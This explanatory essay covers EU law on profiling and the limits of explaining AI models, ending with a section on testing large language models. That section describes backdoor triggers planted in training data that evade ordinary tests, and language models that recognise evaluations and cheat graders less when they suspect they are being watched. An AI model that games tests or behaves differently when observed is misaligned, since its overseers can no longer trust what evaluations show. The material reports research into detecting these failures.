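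### Groups that nobody knows they belong to

A right to contest a decision is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a profile was used. Vedder noted in FIDIS's inventory that often only those who defined a group can identify its members. A company can also hide a sensitive profile behind a trivial one, for instance by selecting people who made a purchase correlated with an illness. Letting people withdraw their data doesn't solve the problem, because each withdrawal changes the profile that the company applies to everyone else.

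Discrimination law protects groups that people recognise, such as women or members of a religion. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter argued in *The Theory of Artificial Immutability* (2022) that algorithms now sort people into groups this law was never written for. Some of these groups are familiar but unprotected, like dog owners or video game players, and others have no name, such as people who move a mouse in a certain way or use a certain web browser. If a lender's model treats users of one browser as bad risks, those users usually have no claim under discrimination law unless their group overlaps enough with a protected one.

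Wachter argues for protecting people whom a model has put in groups that are invisible, unstable and without any social meaning. The law covers race and age partly because people can't change them, and so can't escape the treatment that follows. People in a model's groups can't escape their treatment either, which Wachter calls artificial immutability. The two cases are alike in people's lack of control, but race and sex are also protected because of a long history of oppression, and people grouped by their browser have no such history. They can't be said to suffer the same wrong, though they may have a fair complaint about a refusal they could not have prevented.

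### Air passengers and rules fixed in advance

European courts have had to decide how much of this the law requires. Under the EU's 2016 Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, national police units screen air passengers' booking data for possible terrorists and serious criminals. They can compare the data with lists of wanted people or test it against "pre-determined criteria". These criteria must be targeted, proportionate and specific, and may not be based on traits such as ethnic origin, religion or health. The European Commission gives the example of a passenger who paid cash for a last-minute ticket on a route that drug traffickers use.

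That example is a top-down profile, but Thönnes (2021) reported that before the case was decided, researchers and campaigners generally expected self-learning algorithms to produce the criteria. Such an algorithm might find that terrorists tended to book late, visit the airport toilet often and write messages in a certain language, even if no one had thought of that combination or could explain why it mattered.

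In June 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a challenge by a Belgian human rights group, *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19). It upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly. It held that the word "pre-determined" rules out "artificial intelligence technology in self-learning systems" that can change the assessment, including the criteria and their weights, without human intervention or review (paragraph 194). It added that because such technology is opaque, it may be impossible to tell why a program flagged a particular passenger, which could make human review pointless and deprive passengers of an effective remedy in court (paragraph 195). The court allowed authorities to consider instead "specific features in the factual conduct of persons" who prepare for and take flights, if the authorities' findings and experience suggest that people who act in this way may be involved in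 terrorism or serious crime (paragraph 199).

The two reasons don't exclude the same systems. Paragraph 194 is about models that keep changing, so it wouldn't exclude a neural network that was trained once, frozen and approved by an official. Paragraph 195 would still count against this network, because nobody could say why it had flagged a passenger. An analyst could also use machine learning to find a pattern, then submit it for approval as a simple rule. The judgment doesn't clearly forbid such a rule, which would be fixed and easy to follow even though the pattern was still unexplained.

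The Court prefers top-down profiling because it wants people to set the criteria beforehand, and it wants a match that an officer can review and a judge can check. It does not demand a causal theory, so the police need not show why late cash bookings go with smuggling. The officers' review matters in practice, since by the Court's account they had rejected at least five of every six people whom the automated systems flagged in 2018 and 2019.

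Janneke Gerards, a legal scholar, doubts that putting officials in charge will prevent discrimination. In Verfassungsblog's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (2023), she objects that people are prone to stereotypes too, and that the patterns they think they see can be very stigmatising. An officer who has mostly searched passengers from one country will mostly have caught smugglers from that country, and will sincerely believe that experience has shown whom to search. It is also far from clear that officials' criteria would produce fewer false alarms or be more transparent.

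The objection is a good one, and nothing in paragraph 199 answers it. A written rule has one advantage over both an opaque model and an officer's hunch: a court can read it, and auditors can count whom it flags. But any written rule has that advantage, wherever it came from. To find out whether officials' criteria are fairer or more accurate, someone would have to test them the way researchers test models, and the judgment doesn't order a comparison.

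Gerards has more confidence in the procedural safeguards that the Court added in paragraphs 205 to 212. Officers must check matches by clear and objective standards and document what they do. The people affected must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work, courts must be able to examine them, and supervisory authorities must be able to check for discrimination. Gerards wishes the Court had also required safeguards in the training of algorithms and ways to detect discriminatory results. The Court would then have dealt with prejudice directly instead of assuming that human involvement removes it.

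### Credit scores and the AI Act

Outside policing, the main protection is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect someone. Where the law allows such decisions, the person generally has the right to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the result. For some years it was unclear whether Article 22 covered credit scores, because an agency calculates the score but a bank decides on the loan.

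The Court of Justice settled the point in December 2023 in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, how it had scored her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details as a trade secret. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither the agency nor the bank might have to answer for the result. The test is how the score is used in practice, so a bank can't avoid the ruling just by having a clerk confirm every score.

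*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided in February 2025, concerns what the company then has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because she failed an automated credit check. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". According to the Court, this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. A complex formula isn't enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

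The Court added that it might be enough to tell the customer to what extent different data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, with the limits that Huang and Grote describe, and it works only if the explanation matches what the model does. It also doesn't require an account of causes, so a lender with a scorecard like Bank X's could comply by telling an applicant how many points they lost because of their postcode.

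The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds a right that applies even if a human made the final decision, which is where the GDPR's Article 22 is weakest. Article 86 covers decisions that significantly affect someone and that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit, hiring and policing. The person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". But the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, had postponed the Act's duties for these systems until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, but it may be hard to enforce before they apply.

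Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU AI Act has banned the use of AI systems to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The ban doesn't cover systems that support a human assessment already based on "objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity". This is the closest European law comes to Thomson's demand. The law requires a link between this person and a crime, even if the forecast is accurate and there is a good theory of why people with certain traits offend.

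The word "solely" narrows the ban considerably, since a police force can combine a profile with a few other facts. The ban also generally excludes forecasts about places. Software that sends officers to the same streets every night makes no prediction about any particular resident, even though the officers will stop the people who live there.

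## Why explaining a model is not the same as explaining the world

European law requires explanations of how a model reached its output. Scientists and lenders often hope that what a model relies on will also show why people fall ill or fail to repay, but the common kinds of explanation all address narrower questions.

### Attributions, counterfactuals and readable models

Suppose a lender's model uses two facts about an applicant, whether their income is low and whether their debts are high. Half of all applicants have a low income, half have high debts, and the two are unrelated. The model predicts these chances of default:

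| | Low debts | High debts |
|---|---|---|
| Normal income | 4% | 12% |
| Low income | 8% | 40% |

The average prediction is 16%, so an applicant with both problems is 24 points above average. Feature attribution divides those 24 points between the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, borrows a rule that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains of a joint effort. It reveals the inputs to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. If $v(S)$ is the average prediction when only the inputs in $S$ are known, the share of income is

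$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{income}) - v(\varnothing)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\text{income, debts}) - v(\text{debts})\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}[24 - 16] + \tfrac{1}{2}[40 - 26] = 11$$

Debts get the other 13 points. These figures describe how the model arrived at 40% rather than 16%, but they don't show whether a low income makes anyone default. The separate figures of 11 and 13 also don't show that, in the model, low income or debts alone add fairly little risk and most of the risk comes from having both. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, criticizes attribution in general on these grounds, because one number per input can't express for whom, or in combination with what, the input matters.

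A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the decision, and it can give a different impression from SHAP. SHAP gives this applicant's debts and income nearly equal shares, but if the lender refuses everyone above 10%, the applicant would have got the loan with low debts (8%) and not with a normal income (12%). Such a change may not make someone safer to lend to. Someone who pays off a credit card with an unrecorded loan from a cousin gets a better prediction but owes just as much. Schuster and Boge (2025) say in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that counterfactuals can provide causal information only where they correspond to interventions.

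Some models, such as the table above and Bank X's risk score, need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole model. Researchers noticed the asthma pattern in the pneumonia study by reading a model of this kind. Reading such a model shows how it reaches every output, but it doesn't show why a pattern holds.

### Duplicate inputs

The lender's records might contain each applicant's income twice, as monthly pay and as yearly pay. If one model used only the monthly figure and another only the yearly one, they would make the same prediction for every applicant, so no test on the records could show that either was better. Yet an attribution method that reports which inputs a model uses would attribute income's contribution entirely to monthly pay for the first model and entirely to yearly pay for the second. Both reports would be correct about the models, but a reader who took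 either as a discovery about borrowers would be misled.

One variant of SHAP avoids this conflict by estimating the missing inputs from the known ones. But because monthly pay can be calculated from yearly pay, this variant splits the credit equally between them, even though the model uses only one of them.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to the model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it has no ties. Training can produce two equally good models that rely on two such inputs in opposite orders. A faithful ranking must then differ between the models, but a stable one must be the same for both, so the ranking can only be both if it ties the two inputs. In lending data, income and the ratio of debt to income typically have a correlation of about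 0.7 to 0.85 in absolute value, and over 20 retrainings SHAP can rank each as the main factor about half the time. Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

Their remedy is to train 25 or more models, average the attributions and report ties where the inputs can't be separated. This is useful to a researcher who wants to know what the data can show, but less useful to a refused applicant, because the lender used one particular model and an average over many models doesn't describe it. A tie also doesn't show that two inputs matter equally in the world, since one may cause defaults while the other is only correlated with that cause.

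Equally accurate models can produce different attributions even when their inputs are unrelated, though the differences may be smaller than Li's title suggests. Li generated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula with four independent inputs and applied SHAP to five kinds of model that all predicted the scores well. The attributions varied, but SHAP ranked the two most important inputs correctly for every model. For two of the five models, it reversed the order of the remaining inputs, whose true values were 25 and 24.

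Without a known formula, people can't check an attribution against the truth, so Schuster and Boge propose checking it for consistency. Different methods should explain the same model in the same way. Each method should also give similar explanations for similar models and different explanations for different ones. Popular methods often fail these tests. In some studies, SHAP seldom agreed with LIME, which fits a simple formula to a model's outputs around a single case. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a prediction, have looked very similar for trained networks and untrained ones with random weights. A map can therefore look sensible without reflecting anything the network has learnt.

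Schuster and Boge accept that consistent explanations may all be wrong. Duplicate inputs raise a further difficulty. The two income models give identical outputs, so the criterion would require the same explanation for both, but a faithful method would explain them differently and so fail it. Schuster and Boge allow that comparing models may sometimes require looking at their internal design, as it does here.

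### Predictive clues and causes

Someone deciding what to change needs to know whether changing an input would change the outcome. Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026), in *FADO*, measure this by how much the average outcome would differ if someone set the input high instead of low:

$$E[Y \mid do(X = \text{high})] - E[Y \mid do(X = \text{low})]$$

High and low here mean one standard deviation above and below the input's average. They compared this true effect with SHAP in five small causal structures, using 50 simulated versions of each. The medical examples below only illustrate the structures.

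| How the input relates to the outcome | Example | SHAP | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes the outcome | Smoking, for predicting lung damage | 0.52 | 1.33 |
| Both have a common cause, which the model also sees | The scanner mark, for a model that knows the ward | 0.07 | 0 |
| It causes the outcome through another input | Smoking, for predicting breathlessness from smoking and lung damage | 0.08 | 1.08 |
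| The outcome causes it | A cloudy patch, for predicting infection | 0.52 | 0 |
| The outcome and another input both cause it | Hospital admission, for predicting infection from admissions and injuries | 0.53 | 0 |

The two columns of figures are on different scales, so the useful comparison is between values near zero and values well away from it. On that comparison, SHAP and the true effect don't match in the last three rows. Smoking status adds almost nothing to the predictions of a model that already has data on how damaged someone's lungs are. A health ministry that chose its campaigns by SHAP would ignore smoking and might try to prevent infections by keeping people out of hospital. The SHAP values are still correct, because they measure how much each variable helps the model predict.

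The agreement in the second row depends on the model having the right inputs. If nobody had recorded the ward, SHAP would have given the mark high importance, although the mark's true effect would still have been zero.

FADO is also the name of a neural network that tries to estimate true effects from ordinary records. The researchers trained it on simulated tables for which they could calculate every effect. It did well on the five structures, giving values of about zero where the true effect was zero. It also detected the indirect effect of the input in the third row, but estimated it at only half its true size. On 124 real randomised trials, its estimates of the treatment's effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own results.

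FADO did much worse on a marketing trial in which a shop had emailed randomly chosen customers and recorded who visited its website. The researchers added a column that copied the outcome with some noise, which has the same structure as the cloudy patch. FADO gave this column an effect of 1.03 when the true effect was zero, and it found almost no effect for the email. When several causal structures fit a table equally well, FADO can only average over them, weighted by how common each was in its training simulations. It may help spot suspicious inputs, but an experiment is still needed.

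### What a faithful explanation leaves out

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that even if a model predicts perfectly and an explanation describes the model perfectly, the explanation need not describe the world. Reliability compares the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness compares the explanation with the model. Neither comparison tests whether the model works the way the phenomenon does.

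Their easiest example is the model that detected COVID-19 partly from the side markers on X-rays. Explanation methods correctly highlighted the markers, in the same way they highlighted cloudy lungs. The researchers could tell that the markers were irrelevant only because they knew where the images came from and what radiologists look for. In this case, the model's failure at new hospitals also revealed the problem.

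Suppose that sick patients everywhere lie differently on the X-ray table from healthy ones. A model that detects posture would then make the same predictions as one that detects disease for every patient anyone could find, so validation studies could never tell the two apart, however many hospitals took part. A single sick patient lying as healthy people do would distinguish them, but by assumption no such patient turns up. Someone would have to alter an image or find a ward that positions everybody alike, and they would think of doing so only if they already suspected that the model might be detecting posture instead of disease.

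Oh and Jin then remove the misleading clue and suppose that the model is right about every input. Two calculators can agree on every multiplication even though one adds repeatedly and the other looks up answers in a table. A psychologist who used one of them as a model of how a child multiplies could describe correctly how it works and still be wrong about the child. If the description did fit the child, the psychologist's belief would be true only by luck, because the same evidence would have supported the other calculator equally well. Thomson objected to verdicts based on statistics for much the same reason.

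This last argument is weaker for causes than for mechanisms. If "every input" includes the results of interventions, an observer could recover the causal links from the model's choices alone, under the assumptions of Richens and Everitt's theorems. Only the finer mechanism would stay hidden. But those results would have to come from experiments on the world, which is one of the things Oh and Jin say is missing. Their conclusion holds for the usual case, a model tested only on past records.

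Oh and Jin ask for a further link between the model and the phenomenon, which can come from independent theory, from similar systems whose workings are known, or from an experiment. Building causal assumptions into the model also works, but then the explanation only repeats a link the modeller supplied. Without such a link, they don't even count an explanation as a serious hypothesis, because nothing in it distinguishes real structure from quirks of the training data.

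The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting a model to what it predicts, limits what people can learn from the model more than opacity does. An opaque model that recognises skin cancer can help doctors understand which moles need treatment, because much medical research already links the look of a mole to the disease. A model that predicts people's sexual orientation from their faces has no comparable research behind it, so even a complete account of its workings would explain little about orientation.

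On this view, making an explanation more faithful doesn't by itself reduce link uncertainty, but it can increase it a lot. The highlighted side markers gave the COVID-19 researchers good reason to distrust the model, whereas a highlighted lung would have given them only weak reason to trust it.

Nick Oh, who co-wrote the argument with Jin, had earlier defended explanations of opaque models in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024). Oh argues that these explanations can produce scientific knowledge even when they are only approximate, as long as researchers state the explanations' limits and test the results. Science often advances through simplifications known to be false. Oh's main example is a study by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained models to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue. Research on the disease has concentrated on insulin-producing cells, but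 the best model relied more on other hormone-producing cells and on nerve tissue. The explanations also led the researchers to measure the distance from clusters of hormone-producing cells to fat cells, which was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes after adjusting for age, sex and weight.

The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Both require evidence from outside the model, but they differ over how much that evidence achieves. The diabetes measurements establish only an association, so Oh goes too far in calling the findings genuine contributions to understanding how the disease develops. Fat close to the cells may help cause diabetes, or diabetes may change the tissue. The study produced a good hypothesis, which is a real achievement, but it still needs an experiment to test it.

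### Do readable models cost accuracy?

In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes decisions and use readable ones instead. An explanation produced by a separate method can't fully match the model, because if it did, it could replace the model. If it agrees with the model in 90% of cases, it is wrong about the other 10%, and the person affected can't tell which group their case is in. Many explanations also give too little detail. Rudin showed two nearly identical saliency maps for one picture that were supposed to explain two completely different classifications.

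For data in tables with meaningful columns, Rudin rejected the common objection that readable models are less accurate. Her best-known example is a set of three short rules about age, sex and past offences. It predicted re-arrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, a secret commercial score that may use more than 130 facts about a person. When many different models fit the data about equally well, she argued, at least one is likely to be simple. Having so many models to choose from makes attributions unstable, but it also makes it easier to find a model that needs no attribution.

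Some later evidence supports her. The main example in Sanchez and Yu's *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) is the iterative random forest. An ordinary random forest averages many decision trees. The iterative version retrains the trees several times, favouring the inputs that mattered in earlier rounds, and then extracts the combinations of inputs that keep recurring. It matched ordinary forests at recognising stretches of fruit-fly DNA that control genes. It did better at predicting how human cells edit RNA, raising the area under the precision-recall curve, a score suited to rare outcomes, from 0.44 to 0.51. People can read the extracted combinations but hardly the whole forest, so this is a more limited kind of readability than Rudin's.

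Li goes further and claims that explaining can improve prediction. In Li's system, one language model writes explanations of the patterns in the data, another uses those explanations to make predictions, and a third revises the instructions. The system beat strong competitors at predicting which customers would leave, how long patients would survive and what viewers would click on. But the language models are opaque, so the result isn't evidence about whether a lender could switch to a model that people can understand.

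The case for readable models is much weaker for images, since no short rule over a million pixels will detect pneumonia. Rudin and colleagues have built image classifiers that support each answer with similar parts of training pictures, but a neural network still determines what counts as similar. Where the opaque model is clearly better, London's point still applies that insisting on a readable one would cause some patients to be misdiagnosed. With tabular data, a lender or court that wants to use an opaque model should at least have to show that it performs better than a readable one.

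Oh objects that a readable model is an imperfect simplification of the world, just as an explanation is an imperfect simplification of a model, so it is inconsistent to accept readable models and reject explanations of opaque ones. This is a fair point about science, where both are provisional, but an applicant refused a loan is in a different position. If the lender explains an opaque model, the explanation may misdescribe the model, and the model may also be wrong about the applicant. A readable model may still be wrong about the applicant, but it needs no separate explanation that could misdescribe it, and the applicant can see the rule that the lender actually used.

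Rudin's remedy addresses a model's opacity, but it doesn't explain the causes behind what the model predicts. Anyone can see that past offences count in the three rules, but the rules don't show whether people with more past offences are arrested again because they commit more crimes or because the police watch them more closely.

### From a pattern to a tested hypothesis

Researchers can still use an explanation of a model to decide what to investigate. One of the clearest examples is research on cardiac hypertrophy, a thickening of the heart muscle that restricts how much blood the heart can pump. Geneticists usually search for its causes by testing one genetic variant at a time, which can miss genes that matter mainly in combination. In *Epistasis regulates genetic control of cardiac hypertrophy* (2025), Qianru Wang, Tiffany Tang and colleagues searched for such combinations with a version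 of the iterative random forest.

Researchers estimated the mass of the heart's main pumping chamber from 29,661 scans in the UK Biobank, a large medical database. According to Kay (2026), in *Behind the Science*, they then narrowed 15 million genetic variants to about 1,400 and trained the model, a forest of decision trees, on those. If trees repeatedly used two variants on the same branch, the researchers treated the pair as a possible interaction. Heart specialists reviewed the suggestions without knowing which were the model's top choices and which were middling or random. The best candidates involved three genes, CCDC141, TTN and IGF1R. TTN was already well known from heart disease, while researchers knew little about CCDC141.

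So far the team had explained only the model, and the pairs might have been accidents of the data. To check, they grew human heart muscle cells in the laboratory and used small pieces of RNA to silence the genes, singly and in pairs. They then pumped the cells through narrow channels past a high-speed camera that photographed each one. Kay reports that silencing both genes of any pair significantly reduced the enlargement of the cells. The study also found that the combined effects differed from the sum of the separate ones, as the hypothesis predicted. This second finding was needed to show an interaction, because two genes that work separately would also have a larger effect together than either has alone.

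Sanchez and Yu count four of the model's five suggested genes and interactions as confirmed in the laboratory. Yu also helped lead the heart study, so this count isn't independent. With only five suggestions, the method's true success rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%. The experiment also used cells in a dish, so it doesn't show how much these genes matter in patients. Even so, it intervened on the phenomenon itself, which is the kind of link Oh and Jin ask for. The genetic signal was weak and the model predicted only slightly better than its rivals, but the model's reliability matters much less now that the reason to believe in the interactions comes from the experiment.

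A similar project on Alzheimer's disease hasn't reached that stage. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, examined a model that detects the disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that the model relied mostly on fragment length, which earlier research hadn't linked to Alzheimer's. The company built a simple, readable model from fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from a separate group, where it had an AUC of 0.78. Because the group was so small, the true figure could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.95. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect the disease or only the way the data were collected. The test on new people supports using fragment length as a clue, but it didn't test the biological explanation for why length would be linked to the disease.

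In the heart study, researchers found a hypothesis through a bottom-up search and then tested it with a top-down experiment, combining the two kinds of profiling that FIDIS contrasted. Bank X could have done something similar after it discovered by accident that likely launderers resembled people who apply for loans. One possible reason is that criminals take out loans and repay them with dirty cash, which leaves them with money from a respectable source. If so, launderers should repay unusually early and in cash, and the bank could check this against court-decided cases that weren't used in the original search. If launderers didn't repay this way, the marketing group might still help analysts choose which files to open, but the bank would have no reason to expect the pattern to last.

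## Testing large AI systems from outside and looking inside them

A language model such as Claude or GPT is a neural network that engineers train on a huge amount of text and then train further to act as an assistant. It answers questions, writes programs and, when people run it as an agent, operates computers for hours at a time, whereas a pneumonia model predicts a single outcome. Before releasing a language model, a company needs to know whether it will lie to users, help criminals or ignore its instructions. Nobody can work this out by reading the billions of numbers inside the network, so companies again rely mainly on a record, this time of how the model behaves in tests.

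In effect, the testers profile the model the way Bank X profiles its customers. They collect examples of what it has done and use them to predict what it will do next. The testers lack an explanation of how the network computes its output, whereas critics of profiling mostly wanted an explanation of why a pattern holds in the world.

Many of the limits on testing also apply to large AI systems. A test covers only conditions like those the testers chose, and rare failures are hard to measure. If 10,000 test conversations contain no serious failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a model that has a million conversations a day would fail about 300 times a day.

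In some ways the testers are much better off than the bank, because they can run experiments on the model that a bank can't run on a customer. They can copy the model, give the copies requests that differ by one word, or alter a value inside the network and watch what happens. But a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test, whereas an X-ray looks the same whether or not it is part of one. Launderers also try to look innocent, but they don't know when the bank is testing its software.

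### A flaw that the test data never trigger

Good scores on test data can't rule out a flaw that the data never trigger. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, turned this into a theorem about two models. One of them calculates a score $s(x)$ from the ordinary inputs $x$. The other is identical except that it gives a weight $W$ to one more input, $v$:

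$$s'(x, v) = s(x) + W v$$

If $v$ is zero throughout the test data, $Wv$ is zero too, and the two models give the same output in every test case. Their accuracy, calibration and any other measure calculated from the inputs, outputs and correct answers are therefore identical. An analyst with only these results would have to guess which model is which.

In use, $v$ is sometimes 1, which adds $W$ to the score. In a logistic regression that predicts loan default, a score of −3 means a 5% chance of default, and adding a weight of 8 raises it to 99.3%. Shakhovska and colleagues built a pair of models with this weight. Both had the same result on every test, but in simulated use one was right 82% of the time and the other 41%. They also proved a version of the theorem for inputs that are nearly always close to zero, in which the test results differ slightly. The theorem is an extreme case of underspecification,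 where models that test equally well behave differently in new conditions.

A sensitivity check can distinguish the two models by measuring how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. For $v$, this sensitivity is zero in the sound model and $W$ in the flawed one. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that detecting such a flaw requires access to a model's decision mechanism as well as its predictions. The theorem is correct, but this conclusion is too broad.

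The theorem assumes that the tester has only a fixed sample in which $v$ is always zero. A tester who can choose the inputs can set $v$ to 1 and see the output change, without looking inside the model. Shakhovska and colleagues say that under the theorem's constraints, nobody can certify that a model is free of such flaws if outsiders can reach it only through a vendor's interface. But such an interface normally lets people send any input they like. The difficulty is knowing which inputs to send. A tester can try each input of a model that has twelve, but if the flaw depends on a five-word phrase from a vocabulary of 20,000 words, there are about $3 \times 10^{21}$ phrases to try.

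The sensitivity check can fail as well. If the flawed model contains $Wv^2$ instead of $Wv$, its slope with respect to $v$ is $2Wv$, which is zero wherever $v$ is zero. Since $v$ is zero throughout the test data, this model has exactly the same sensitivities there as the sound one. If $v$ can only be 0 or 1, then $v^2 = v$, so the two flawed models give the same output for every input that can occur, but the check would catch the one with $Wv$ and pass the one with $Wv^2$. A person who read the formulas would notice the $W$ in both, but nobody can read a network with billions of weights in this way.

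Shakhovska and colleagues also compared the two kinds of evidence on real data. They planted a rare cue in some of the popular messages in a training set of Telegram messages about war, then trained a simple model to predict which messages people would forward most. An attacker could then add the cue to any message to make the model rate it as popular. The strongest attack worked in 88% of cases, against a base rate of 28%. Accuracy on matching validation data rose from 73% to 89%, so a tester who watched only accuracy would have thought the model was improving.

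The attack did show in the weights. The researchers measured how far the model's reliance on each feature had drifted from that of a trusted earlier version, on a scale where 0 means no change. The drift rose from 0.10 to 0.18, and it rose and fell with the attack's success (correlation 0.79). This is an advantage for internal evidence, but a smaller one than it seems, because even under the strongest attack the model would have passed the study's own limit for acceptable drift, which is 0.20.

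Internal evidence did worse in their test of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. When they planted a trigger phrase in 20% of one class of training messages, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 39% without planting, but the model's results on clean test data hardly changed. A check of which words the model relied on also missed the trigger. The researchers did only one run at each level of planting, but the reason the check failed is plain. They ran it on clean messages too, and looking inside a model doesn't help if the flaw is inactive at the time.

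### When a model recognises a test

This problem can arise without anyone planting a trigger, because any difference between testing and ordinary use can serve as one if the model detects it and acts differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, the testers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that no finite set of behavioural tests can distinguish a model that has the intended aims from one that only acts as if it does when tested. Adding evidence from the network's internal states may narrow the possibilities, but the paper doesn't claim that this would guarantee an answer. Employers face the same logical limit when they assess job applicants and new employees, and they manage despite it. The problem is pressing for language models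 because there is growing evidence that they recognise tests.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, describes an early case. According to Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to be 0% misaligned when Anthropic, the company that makes it, ran its tests for misaligned behaviour. But the model had got much better than earlier ones at realising that it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers looked at its activations, the internal values that a network computes as it processes text. They compared the activations for a prompt that described a test with those for a prompt that described a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model worked:

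$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h_{\text{test}} - h_{\text{real}})$$

Here $h$ stands for the model's activations at some point in the network, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The altered model did not seem to respond as if it were being tested, so the researchers could resume measuring its behavior.

This is an intervention on the model, like moving the side markers between X-rays. But changing the activations may disrupt more than the model's ability to recognize tests, so if the altered model behaves worse, general damage may be part of the reason. Subtracting random values of the same size would show how much such damage affects its behavior.

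Testers can sometimes notice that a model recognises a test without using interpretability tools, because many models write out their reasoning before they answer and may mention that they suspect a test. But in June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 did not always put this awareness into words. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised Anthropic's report, in about 24% of training episodes on coding tasks with a strong temptation to cheat the grader, the model had a hidden awareness that something was grading it. Almost all of this awareness was visible only with interpretability tools.

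By November, researchers had measured the same two generations of models both internally and behaviourally. The internal measurement comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

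For the behavioural measurement, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave the models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In half of the comparison, the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark that measures how agents behave. Fable is the same underlying model as Mythos, with stronger safeguards against misuse.

| | Version 5.1 | Version 5.2 |
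|---|---|---|
| Transcripts in which recognition of a test shaped a choice (Mythos) | 35% | 43% |
| Cheating without the added line (Fable) | 57% | 34% |
| Cheating with the added line (Fable) | 53% | 7% |

The internal measure rose by less than a quarter from one version to the next, while the effect of the added line went from 4 percentage points to 27. The comparison is rough because the two measurements used different tasks, and one concerns what the model noticed by itself while the other concerns what it was told. peralice also calls the result very tentative, since it comes from a couple of days' work on one task. But the comparison suggests that how often a model recognises tests is a poor guide to how much this changes its behaviour.

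cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic published the first kind of number without the second. A reader who learns that recognition shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts doesn't know whether it made the model more honest or less so, or by how much. If the effect were always like the one peralice found, the tests would make the model look much safer than it is. peralice also gave Fable 5.2 an ordinary programming task with a known loophole, and it cheated there.

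### How much of the network to understand

Subtracting one set of activations from another takes very little understanding of the network. Mechanistic interpretability, as many of its researchers conceived it, has the much more ambitious goal of finding the internal computations that produce a network's behaviour, ideally all of them.

*The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known call for looking inside models. Amodei argued that companies want to detect deceit, but can't rely on a model's behaviour to reveal it, because a deceitful model may also deceive its testers. He wanted something like an MRI scan that would reveal a model's tendency to lie or seek power, and said that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

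A single neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. They hope that each item, or feature, will stand for one concept. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model, though he thought even a small one might contain a billion. Its researchers had also traced some of the steps between features. When someone asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with the feature for "capital" leads the model to answer Austin.

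Amodei also mentioned an exercise in which one team trained a fault into a model and other teams tried to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues reported in March 2025 that three of the four teams succeeded. Those three had access to the network and its training data, while the fourth could only send the model prompts. Searching the data helped the successful teams a great deal, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

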